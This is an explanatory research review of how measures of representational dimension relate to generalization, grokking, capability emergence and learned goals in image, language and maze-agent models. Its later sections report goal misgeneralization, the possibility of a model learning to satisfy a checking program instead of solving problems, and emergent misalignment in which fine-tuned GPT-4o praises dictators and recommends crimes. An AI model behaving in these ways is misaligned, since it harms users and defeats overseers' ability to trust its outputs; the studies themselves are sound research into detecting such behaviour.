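A user may later want a network to recognize new classes, which may differ in ways the old classes did not. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) looked for warning signs measurable on the old classes alone.

They treat the activities for all pictures of one class as a cloud of points and ask how easily a flat boundary can separate the clouds. To find out, they project the clouds onto a random set of directions and record whether separation is still possible. N is the smallest number of directions for which it succeeds at least half the time, so a lower N means that the classes are easier to separate. It has an exact formula:

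N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

- P is the number of classes.
- D, the effective dimension, measures how many directions the points in a class vary along. It gives most weight to the points that matter for placing a boundary.
- R, the effective radius, is the spread of a class relative to the size of its average activity.
- Ψ, the utility, runs from 0 to 1. It falls when the network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate.

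For two classes with D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.9, N is about 11. Halving D to 5 also halves N, to about 5.6. Shrinking R lowers N too, but with a limit. Once each class is almost a single point, further shrinking cannot make the classes much easier to separate. In the formula, 1/R² keeps growing, but Ψ falls towards zero and cancels the growth.

By this formula, a network that compresses its classes into fewer dimensions has an easier task, at least for those classes. To see what happens with new classes, Chou and colleagues trained five kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and optimizer. All the networks reached more than 99% accuracy on the training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images. They then froze the networks and trained linear probes to recognize the 100 different classes in another data set, CIFAR-100.

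Networks with similar accuracy on the old classes could differ sharply on the new ones. Those with lower effective dimension and utility did worse, as did those with a lower participation ratio within each class. Accuracy on the old classes was a weak and inconsistent predictor of accuracy on the new ones. The pattern held for different network sizes and optimizers, and when the new classes came from ImageNet.

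A likely reason is that a network discards variation that is irrelevant to its training task, just as the layout with one cluster per shape discards colour. Chou and colleagues describe this as overspecialization, though they have not shown which features their networks lost.

Earlier research on neural collapse also found both benefits and costs. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites one study in which collapse carried over to new classes and another in which limiting collapse during pretraining improved transfer. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these findings by proposing that within-class variation needs to collapse only along the directions a decision depends on. This agrees with the error formula of Wakhloo and colleagues, in which noise does less harm when it lies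 outside the directions that encode the relevant variables. A network can keep many dimensions of variation within each class and still separate its classes well.

### A test on released networks

Chou and colleagues then tried to predict which of two versions of a network would transfer better. The PyTorch software library offers two sets of trained weights for each of 20 architectures, and the newer set always has higher ImageNet accuracy. The researchers measured both sets on ImageNet and predicted that one would do better on new tasks only if both its effective dimension and its utility were clearly higher. They tested these predictions with linear probes on nine other data sets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

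A network called RegNet Y-1.6GF shows how large the difference can be:

| | Older weights | Newer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 11.06 | 8.60 |
| Utility | 0.933 | 0.909 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.95% | 80.88% |
| Probe accuracy on aircraft | 42.75% | 25.86% |
| Probe accuracy on cars | 53.89% | 40.58% |

The rule was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), which covered 14 architectures on each of the nine data sets. Chou and colleagues report that choosing the weights with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time. Other geometric measures, including the participation ratio and a measure of neural collapse, scored between 62% and 76%.

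This evidence is weaker than it seems. The rule favoured the older weights for 13 of the 14 architectures, and always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons (67%). The geometric rule did better only because it correctly favoured the newer weights for one architecture, Wide ResNet. Eight of the 14 architectures belong to the RegNet family, so they are not independent tests. Changes in how PyTorch's developers trained the newer weights could also have lowered dimension and harmed transfer without one causing the other.

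The rule did badly on the two largest vision transformers, which differ in design from most of the other networks. It was right on only one of nine data sets for ViT-H and four of nine for ViT-L. The advantage of better starting weights also faded when the researchers retrained whole networks on the new task instead of training only a probe. Both versions then reached similar accuracy, though networks with the older weights sometimes learned faster at first.

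### How much of the disagreement remains

The studies disagree less once we separate what they measured from what they tried to predict:

| Study | Measure | Points included | Performance predicted | Dimension of better networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansuini and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | All classes together | Old classes | Lower |
| Mordacq and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | All classes together | Probes on several data sets | Lower |
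| Yu, Ma and colleagues | Local intrinsic dimension | Neighbouring pictures | ImageNet classes | Lower |
| Yadav | Participation ratio | All classes together | ImageNet classes | Higher |
| Chou and colleagues | Effective dimension and utility | Each class separately | New classes | Higher |

These studies all used a network's final representation, so the choice of layer explains little of their disagreement. The choice of measure can explain why Yadav's result differs from that of Ansuini and colleagues, because tight, evenly spaced classes have a low intrinsic dimension but a high participation ratio. The difference between old and new classes can explain why compression looks helpful in one study and harmful in another.

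The results of Mordacq and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the others, because low intrinsic dimension predicted good performance even on data sets other than the one used to measure it. Most of their models were not trained on a fixed set of class labels, so training did less to push examples of the same class toward a single representation. Their models also varied widely in quality, while the networks that Chou and colleagues compared were about equally good at their original task.

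Both patterns could hold if learning first removes useless variation and later removes variation that new tasks would need. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalize poorly, which fits the first half of this explanation. Calculating both intrinsic dimension and the class-by-class measures on the same networks would test it directly, but neither team did this.

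### One network over time

Comparing trained networks can show which is likely to perform better, but not when a particular network learned something. Two networks could differ in dimension because of their architecture or size, which normally stay fixed during training.

In Yadav's training experiment, which followed 11 networks from six families on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio predicted final accuracy earlier in training than accuracy itself did. This might help a developer abandon a poor design early. But the ratio may only have distinguished the better architectures from the worse ones, without marking any change within a run. Even for one architecture, a given ratio did not have a fixed meaning. ResNet-18 had a ratio of 4.1 and an accuracy of 94.4% in this experiment, but 9.8 and 86.8% in the noise experiment.

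Tracking a single network through training gives more relevant evidence. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) describes earlier work by Ma and colleagues, who measured the intrinsic dimension of the last layer. With correct labels, the dimension fell throughout training as test accuracy rose. When some labels were wrong, the dimension fell at first and then rose as the network began to memorize the wrong labels, while test accuracy rose and then fell.

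A steady fall in dimension is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the network is finding a general rule or that it is discarding information that later tasks will need. Accuracy and dimension also tend to change steadily over a run, so they will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Very early measurements may be even less useful, since Mordacq and colleagues found intrinsic dimension uninformative during DINO's first ten passes through the data.

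Like the CoinRun agents, the networks that Chou and colleagues compared performed similarly in training and differed afterwards. But the researchers trained a new readout for the new classes, so they measured what information each network had kept, not how it would use it. When they tested the original readouts on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures of the old classes, the link with compression disappeared, and ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

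Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension may indicate reliance on shortcuts, such as recognizing cows by the grass around them. Even if they are right, the measure shows only how many features there are, not which ones.

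## Evidence from language models across layers and training

Language models are convenient for studying how a single network changes during training, because some developers publish checkpoints saved along the way. The most widely studied are the Pythia models from EleutherAI and the OLMo-2 models from AI2. Both process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learn to predict the next token. Researchers usually measure activity at the last token of a passage, because only the activity there can reflect all of it.

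### Collapse, expansion and contraction

Li and colleagues ran 15,000 passages of web text through successive checkpoints of both families and calculated the effective rank of the last layer's activity. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, fell almost steadily. Effective rank went through three phases:

1. It collapsed within a short time, while the learning rate was still ramping up.
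2. It expanded two- to threefold.
3. It contracted, as variance became concentrated along the leading directions.

The same sequence of phases appeared in models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and in their middle layers as well as the last. The number of phases may vary, since the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

The expansion coincided with the memorization of short phrases. Li and colleagues measured this by comparing each Pythia model with a program that finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, then predicts whatever usually followed it there. On questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, these runs were at most five tokens long in 89% of cases. The rank correlation between the program's probabilities and the model's rose during the expansion, peaked near its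 end, and then levelled off or fell slightly.

Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science exam, improved during both the expansion and the contraction. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose suddenly at about the time memorization peaked, and most of the improvement came during the contraction. Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA depends more on information from far back in the text, which the models learned to use in the third phase. The scoring may also contribute to the sudden rise, because a model has to produce a TriviaQA answer itself, and gradual improvement may not show until the right answer becomes the most likely one.

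Across the checkpoints of six models, SciQ accuracy correlated negatively with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.62 and −0.89. This is weak evidence that a lower rank improves accuracy, because accuracy also rose while the rank was expanding. The correlation is probably negative because a large share of the checkpoints were taken while the rank was contracting.

### How common and rare tokens can produce the phases

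Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a toy model without language. The model turns each input into a few features, and a linear readout uses these to score every class, as a language model scores every possible next token. Training adjusts the features and readout together to make the correct class more probable.

The three phases appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and there were fewer features than classes. When the researchers removed either condition, effective rank rose and then levelled off. Language models meet both conditions, because a few words are very frequent and the vocabulary is much larger than the width of a layer.

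In the toy model, the common classes separate first, and the features line up with the readout along the directions that separate them. The representation then expands as predictions for the common classes become more confident. Finally, the rare classes begin to separate. With no unused directions left, the model encodes them along existing ones, mainly the strongest. The strength σᵢ of a direction grows according to

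rate of change of σᵢ = η · gᵢ · σᵢ

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ measures how hard the remaining errors push along that direction. If gᵢ were the same for every direction, all the strengths would grow by the same factor and effective rank would not change. It falls when the strongest direction also gets the strongest push.

The toy model is linear and learns each input independently, so it leaves out much of what happens in a real language model. But its effective rank still rises and falls, even though it has no questions to answer and no new inputs to handle. The three phases could therefore come from learning common tokens before rare ones, and a contraction alone does not show that a model has begun to generalize.

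### Which directions a model needs

In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed some principal components from the activity of fully trained models and retested the models on SciQ. Each question has four options, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| Directions kept | Pythia-1B | OLMo-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.838 | 0.970 |
| Only the leading 10 | 0.225 | 0.155 |
| Only the leading 50 | 0.318 | 0.308 |
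| All except the leading 10 | 0.849 | 0.966 |
| All except the leading 50 | 0.835 | 0.970 |

On SciQ, the models did just as well without the 50 directions with the most variance, and those directions alone were not enough for the task. Li and colleagues conclude that researchers should use measures that cover all the eigenvalues, such as effective rank. The result is a bigger problem for the participation ratio than for effective rank, because the participation ratio depends mostly on the largest eigenvalues, which in these models belong to directions that SciQ hardly needs. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that models answer better because variance has moved into the leading directions.

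### Effective rank after pretraining

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, through three stages of the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it earns a reward when a program confirms that its answer is correct, which is possible for many mathematics problems. Effective rank rose steadily during the first two stages and fell steadily during the third.

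Li and colleagues suspected that the rise under supervised fine-tuning reflects memorization of the examples. To investigate, they took checkpoints from different stages of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model's pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations. Longer pretraining improved predictions on new conversations from Anthropic-HH, but not on AlpacaFarm, a different collection.

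They also fine-tuned each checkpoint on AlpacaFarm and had another language model compare its answers with those of the Anthropic-HH version, using a standard set of prompts that favours AlpacaFarm's style. With longer pretraining, the Anthropic-HH version's win rate fell from 14% to 9%. The effective rank of the starting checkpoints also rose, and the researchers infer that models with a higher rank are more sensitive to the choice of fine-tuning data. However, the length of pretraining changed along with the rank, so either could be responsible.

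For the reinforcement learning stage, they measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. After 2,400 steps of this training, the model did better than before on a set of competition mathematics problems when k was 16, but worse when k was 256. To see how this can happen, suppose one model has a 50% chance per attempt on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, while another has a 1% chance per attempt on every problem. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model solves about 50% of the problems and the second about 15%. With 256 attempts, the first still solves about 50%, but the second solves about 92%.

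The loss of rank under reinforcement learning therefore accompanied more reliable and less varied answers, but it did not show which goal the model had learned. A model with the goal of solving the problem earns the same reward as one with the goal of satisfying the checking program, as long as the program makes no mistakes. Li and colleagues did not test a case where the two goals lead to different answers.

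### A peak in the middle layers

Dimension also changes from layer to layer within a single model. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran 20-token passages through five models, each with 32 layers of 4,096 units. They estimated intrinsic dimension with Gride, a nearest-neighbour method. In every model, the dimension was far below the number of units and rose to a peak partway through the network. In four of the models, the peak began at about layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20.

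Around the start of the peak, probes became much worse at recovering the number of tokens in a passage. Probes for grammar and meaning, such as whether a sentence was well formed or described two events in a plausible order, came close to their best accuracy within the peak. Linear readouts trained to detect toxic comments or tell positive film reviews from negative ones did too. The researchers describe this as a shift from surface features to abstract ones. "Abstract" has a looser meaning here than in the monkey experiments, because the language model researchers did not test whether a readout trained in one context worked in another.

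The peak emerges during training. Untrained models did not have one, and in trained models it was much smaller when the researchers shuffled the words of the text. As Pythia-6.9B trained, its intrinsic dimension rose in every layer and the peak became sharper. In models that predicted text better, the peak tended to start in an earlier layer (a rank correlation of 0.65 between starting layer and prediction error). These models also tended to have a higher peak, but that relationship was not statistically significant. Both results come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text.

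Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of a Pythia model fell late in training, while Cheng and colleagues found that the same model's intrinsic dimension kept growing. Both results can be correct, as with the image model DINO. Effective rank falls if a few directions gain variance faster than the others, but neighbouring passages may still differ in a growing number of independent ways. The teams also used different texts, which may explain part of the difference in their results.

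Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, studied what the peak in intrinsic dimension contains by training a linear model on each layer of several models to predict the recorded brain activity of people listening to podcasts. The layers with the highest intrinsic dimension were usually the best predictors, or within a layer or two of them. Over the training of Pythia-6.9B, intrinsic dimension and prediction accuracy rose together, with a correlation of 0.96 across layers and checkpoints. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, reported that the first phase, which builds abstractions, takes up fewer layers as training continues.

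Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello tested whether high dimension is enough to predict brain activity by assigning each word a random vector and passing it through a random nonlinear function. These random features could have a higher intrinsic dimension than any layer of the language models, but their correlation with brain activity levelled off at about 0.04, compared with more than 0.1 for the best layers. The researchers conclude that high dimension is a by-product of learning rich features of language, not the reason those features predict brain activity.

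Two ways of improving a model on the same task can also give its representations different dimensions. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3-8B on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The intrinsic dimension of its representations peaked at 14 near layer 16. The peak was 16.5 when the prompt included five solved examples and 21 after fine-tuning, although the researchers chose the amount of fine-tuning to roughly match the accuracy with five examples. Llama-2-7B, an older and less accurate model, had no clear peak.

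### Measures based on weights

Some researchers use "intrinsic dimension" for a property of a network's weights instead of its activity. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how many numbers they would have to adjust to teach a pretrained model a new task. Let θ₀ be the model's D pretrained weights. Instead of adjusting all of them, they set

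θ = θ₀ + P(v)

where v is a list of only d adjustable numbers and P is a fixed random function that spreads them over all D weights. The fine-tuning intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that achieves 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gives an accuracy of 85%, for example, the target is 76.5%.

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large, which has hundreds of millions of weights, could learn to tell whether two sentences are paraphrases by adjusting only 207 numbers. They also pretrained the smaller RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured how many numbers it needed every 10,000 steps. The count fell steadily for six tasks that the model never saw in pretraining, and no distinct event marked the arrival of a capability. Pretraining thus made later learning simpler, and lower counts went with better performance on held-out examples.

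Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used a similar measure to compare ways of writing out the solution to a problem. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a Google model, on school mathematics problems with 14 styles of solution. For each style, they repeated the training with different numbers of adjustable parameters and recorded the smallest number that reached a fixed training accuracy. They then tested a fully fine-tuned model on six sets of problems, five of which included reworded questions, irrelevant sentences or harder arithmetic. These are some of the results:

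| Style of solution | Adjustable parameters needed (millions) | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 5,246 | 7.2% |
| Brief explanation with four irrelevant steps | 2,730 | 21.4% |
| Equations only | 533 | 22.1% |
| Brief explanation | 3.9 | 32.6% |
| Program that the model works through itself | 1.5 | 38.9% |
| Program that a computer runs | 1.5 | 46.2% |

Across the 14 styles, the rank correlation between needing fewer parameters and scoring higher was 0.93. The correlation with score was 0.82 for how predictable the solutions were to the model before training, and only 0.31 for their length. This is good evidence that the number of parameters needed tracks how well a skill generalizes to altered problems. However, using this measure for monitoring would take a lot of compute, because each value requires up to 30 separate training runs. It also needs a task chosen in advance,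 so it could not reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test.

Another weight-based measure, the local learning coefficient, describes how precisely training has to set the weights. All the nearby weight settings that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε form a region around the current weights. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

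If a model has two weights, w₁ and w₂, measured from their best values, and the loss is w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below ε is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is w₁², the second weight has no effect, the region is a strip of width 2√ε, and λ is ½. If the loss is w₁⁴, it rises more slowly near the minimum, and λ is ¼. A lower coefficient therefore indicates a simpler solution, one in which the weights can vary more without raising the loss much.

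Researchers cannot calculate this volume directly for a real network. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) estimated the coefficient by taking 500 small random steps that stayed close to the current weights and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Billa found no distinct change in the coefficient before small models learned a task, and cites two earlier studies in which it changed at the same time as behaviour.

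### Grokking

In grokking, a network learns its training examples perfectly but fails on new ones until it has trained for much longer. Grokking is a useful test for measures of dimension because training accuracy is already perfect and can't be used to predict the improvement.

*Less is More* (2025) trained small language models on addition modulo 197, in which the sum starts again from 0 when it reaches 197. It tracked the average intrinsic dimension of small neighbourhoods of points in the last layer. The dimension rose in the first few thousand steps of every run. When the training set contained enough of the possible sums, the dimension then dropped, and the models began to solve new problems. With only 10% or 15% of the sums, it stayed nearly flat after the initial rise, and the models did not generalize within the 60,000 steps shown. *Relating Regularization and Generalization through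 the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations* (2022) found a similar sudden drop in models that learned modular division.

These results connect dimension to generalization because the runs differed in whether they generalized, not in whether they fitted the training examples. The measure needs no held-out problems or labels, so a developer could use it to detect generalization without a test set. *Less is More* describes it as predicting grokking, but the drop in dimension began at the same time as accuracy on new problems started to rise, so it would give no advance notice.

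The same measure was useful for the paper's model that tracks what a user wants during a conversation. The loss on held-out conversations reached its minimum after 7,500 batches, which would normally suggest stopping. But the dimension kept falling and accuracy on the task kept improving until both levelled off at around 25,000 batches. In another model, trained to recognize emotions, the dimension fell from 9.9 to about 7.3 in the first pass through the data and then rose to about 8. The model was overfitting by then, though it was still getting better at recognizing rare emotions.

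Dimension can also fall long after a network generalizes. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, measured the effective rank of the embedding, the learned table of vectors that represents the input numbers. At grokking, the rank was three to five times its final value, and it took at least 10,000 more steps to settle. Two networks had ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking. After more training, one had fallen to 12, while the other, which had only partly generalized, was still at about 42.

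The length of this delay depended on the network's design. In one transformer, the type of network used for language models, 87% of the compression was complete when the model generalized. When Truong added layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales the activity in each layer, only 25% was complete at that point. Dimension may therefore fall at different times in different models for reasons unrelated to what they are learning.

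At least one measure does change before grokking. Truong cites work by Sivasankar on modular addition, a task that networks can solve by representing numbers as waves. A measure of how well the network's parts had synchronized around these waves reached the level it later held about 1,700 steps before grokking on average. But using this measure requires knowing how the network will solve the task, and dimension is attractive because it can be measured without that knowledge.

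### Whether dimension changes before a capability appears

Billa tested this directly by training transformers of six sizes, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight tasks such as copying, sorting and multiplication, each at three levels of difficulty. At up to 256 checkpoints, Billa measured accuracy and the effective rank of the last layer's activity on 200 examples of each task. Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row.

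Effective rank collapsed in the first 200 to 1,000 training steps, then recovered, and accuracy on the hard tasks rose later. In every hard case Billa counted, effective rank reached its lowest point before the model learned the task. Billa concludes that effective rank is a reliable precursor of capabilities that are difficult for a model, and can indicate whether a capability will emerge but not when.

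The data do not support this conclusion. Billa classified tasks as hard because models took thousands of steps to learn them, and the rank reached its minimum within about 1,000 steps on every task. Any event that always happens early in training would have had the same perfect record. Two other measures, loss curvature and gradient diversity, also scored 100% in the smallest model. Billa's count excludes the hardest multiplication task for that model, which never learned it. Among the hard tasks, the minimum rank did not predict which one a model would learn first.

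The Pythia results have the same problem. On a logical deduction task, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's effective rank reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Accuracy was still zero at step 10,000, then rose to 24% by step 50,000 and 50% by step 143,000. Billa counts this as about 49,000 steps of warning. But the 410-million-parameter model's rank also collapsed to a similar minimum at step 32, and its accuracy never exceeded 28% and later fell to 4%. Treating the early collapse as a sign of a coming ability would have produced a false alarm for the smaller model.

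Billa's linear probes provide better evidence that a model can contain information before using it. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five digits, it never got a whole sequence right, but a probe could recover 81% of the individual digits. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since 81% accuracy per digit would give only about 35% accuracy on five-digit sequences if errors were independent. Probes can also succeed before the model has learned anything, as they did on the number-comparison task, where they were already accurate when the model's weights were random.

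A fairer test of dimension would compare many runs of the same model, only some of which acquire an ability, and check whether their dimension curves differ before their behaviour does. The grokking runs in *Less is More* come closest to this design, and their dimension curves separated at about the same time as their accuracy.

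## Experiments on which goal an agent has learned

To test whether dimensionality tracks an agent's goal, researchers need agents that are about equally capable but pursue different goals. Several teams have trained such agents in small simulated mazes and worked out which parts of training determine the goal. Others have searched the activity of language models for goals and character traits.

### How often training must separate two goals

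Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can end with the wrong goal if it rarely includes levels that distinguish that goal from the right one. To find out how rare is too rare, they trained a simulated mouse in three grid worlds:

- In the first, the mouse earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. It could learn to go to the corner instead.
- In the second, the cheese usually sits on a dish, so the mouse could learn to go to the dish.
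- In the third, the mouse collects keys and spends them on opening chests, which give the reward. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys wastes time collecting too many.

With ordinary training, the mouse learned the intended goal in the first and third worlds only when about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the second world, 1% was enough. Below these thresholds, the mouse still did well on ordinary levels but competently pursued the wrong goal on distinguishing levels.

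The researchers then put their proposed remedy into practice by repeating the levels where the mouse fell furthest short of the best possible reward. The strongest version of this method worked in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. However, it found the best possible reward by using a program that solved each level, and developers rarely have such a program for realistic tasks. Another version replaced the best possible reward with the highest reward the mouse had earned on that level. This version did worse than ordinary training in the world with keys and chests. The mouse seldom got a high reward on distinguishing levels by chance, so the method underestimated how much reward the mouse was missing.

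### The preferences of maze agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history affects its goal. They trained 298 agents, each with a different training history, to find an object in randomly generated mazes of 8 × 8 squares. The object was a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring. Each agent trained on one goal object for 3 million steps, and some then trained on a second for another 3 million. In some cases, the maze also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

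Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never been a goal in any agent's training, and ran 100 trials for each of the 276 possible pairs. Training had not required the agents to rank these objects, so their choices could have been erratic or circular.

To see whether the choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. Under this system, an agent chooses object A over object B with probability

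1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

A lead of 100 points, for example, means the agent has a 64% probability of choosing the higher-scoring object. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents therefore had fairly coherent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between.

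Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour did. An agent trained to find a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But diamonds were less salient, and an agent trained to find a red diamond mostly pursued red objects. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

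### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, called latents, and simulates how training would change them. It works as follows:

1. A matrix S converts the latents w into a value for each of ten features (four colours and six shapes). An object's value, v, is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape.
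2. In a maze with objects a and b, the predicted probability of reaching a first is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1). The 1 represents running out of time without reaching either.
3. To simulate a stage of training, the method repeatedly adjusts w to increase p + τ·h(p), where p is the predicted probability of reaching the goal. The entropy h(p) is highest when p is ½, so a larger τ produces a less reliable agent.
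4. If there is a second stage, it starts from the latents that the first stage produced.
5. An outer loop adjusts S, τ and the latents' starting value until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible. All 298 agents share the same 57 fitted numbers.

When there is no distractor, each stage moves the value of the goal object towards 1/τ. It also changes the value of every other object, depending on how similar the fitted matrix makes it to the goal. Brown and Young's fitted τ is 0.698, so the target is 1.43, which corresponds to reaching a lone goal 81% of the time. If we start every value at zero for simplicity and run each stage to completion, their fitted matrix gives these results:

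| Training history | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives the red cross a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. This value has to rise by only 0.83 to reach the target, and part of that increase goes to the value of red. The value of the cross shape therefore ends at 0.36, compared with 0.97 for an agent trained only on the red cross. The simulation thus reproduces how early goals persist and interfere with later ones.

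Across all agents, the method predicted the more frequent choice in 87.71% of cases, or 79.03% when Brown and Young ignored trials in which the agent reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used for fitting, but the method did nearly as well on training histories left out of the fitting. Its average error on those histories, measured by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed frequencies, was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, which suggests that order has only a small effect on average.

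The main limitations are that Brown and Young used one kind of network and one simple task, and trained only one agent for each history. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of separate values for its features, which suits coloured shapes but might not suit more complicated goals.

### Three meanings of a low-dimensional goal

Brown and Young found that predictions stopped improving once there were eight latents. This number follows from the design of the experiment. The objects in training, including distractors, combined four colours with four shapes, so in this model training can change the feature values in at most seven independent ways, and the shared starting point adds one more. Eight latents would therefore be enough however the networks worked internally. Brown and Young also fitted the latents to choices and did not measure activity, so their result does not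 mean that the agents' goals occupied eight dimensions of activity.

Someone who calls a goal low-dimensional could be making any of three claims:

- A few variables predict the agent's choices.
- A few directions in the agent's activity carry its goal, so changing the activity along them changes what it pursues.
- The agent's activity as a whole has a low dimension.

Brown and Young's results support only the claim about choices. An agent that always prefers red might represent this preference with a different pattern of activity in every maze, and then no small set of directions would encode its goal. Another agent might encode its goal along a single direction but use hundreds more for walls, positions and routes. Its overall activity would then be high-dimensional, and its participation ratio or effective rank would indicate little about the goal.

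### Probes for beliefs and plans

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for goal-related information in the activity of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to move to a marked square one step at a time.

They trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activity just before it began to reason about its next move. Each probe took the activity and the coordinates of one square, and predicted whether that square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. On 11 × 11 grids, a small nonlinear network was right 75.7% of the time and a linear probe 39.1%. The nonlinear probe's most likely location for the goal was, on average, less than two squares from the true location, even on the largest grids.

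The researchers conclude that the model encodes its map nonlinearly, but the design of the linear probe could also explain the gap. It adds a contribution from the activity to one from the coordinates, so it cannot learn that the goal is at (3, 5) for one pattern of activity and at (5, 3) for another, even if the activity encodes both of the goal's coordinates linearly. A probe that predicted the coordinates directly would be a fairer test of whether a few directions encode the location.

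Comparing the agent's moves with the reconstructed maps helps distinguish mistaken beliefs from a lack of purpose. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be chance, since there are only four possible moves, but the result suggests many errors came from an inaccurate map rather than from pursuing another goal.

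Other probes predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time after. Longer plans were harder to recover. Before reasoning, the same probe got all of the next five moves right in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after. The model's activity thus seems to shift from representing the grid to selecting the next move.

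To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers replaced the activity in one layer with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices did not change. They changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

The probes also looked for a location specified in the prompt, not a goal the model acquired in training. The agent's behaviour hinted at such a goal. When the grid contained a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of trials, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe for the marked square would not have revealed this tendency.

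### Directions that change a model's character

Emergent misalignment is stronger evidence that a few directions can control behaviour. It occurs when a language model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example also behaves badly in many other contexts. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start to praise dictators or recommend crimes.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, studied this in GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large set, here 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 directions along which activity had increased most after fine-tuning on bad examples, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activity. Adding the ten directions with the strongest effect on misaligned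 behaviour made the original model misbehave, and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

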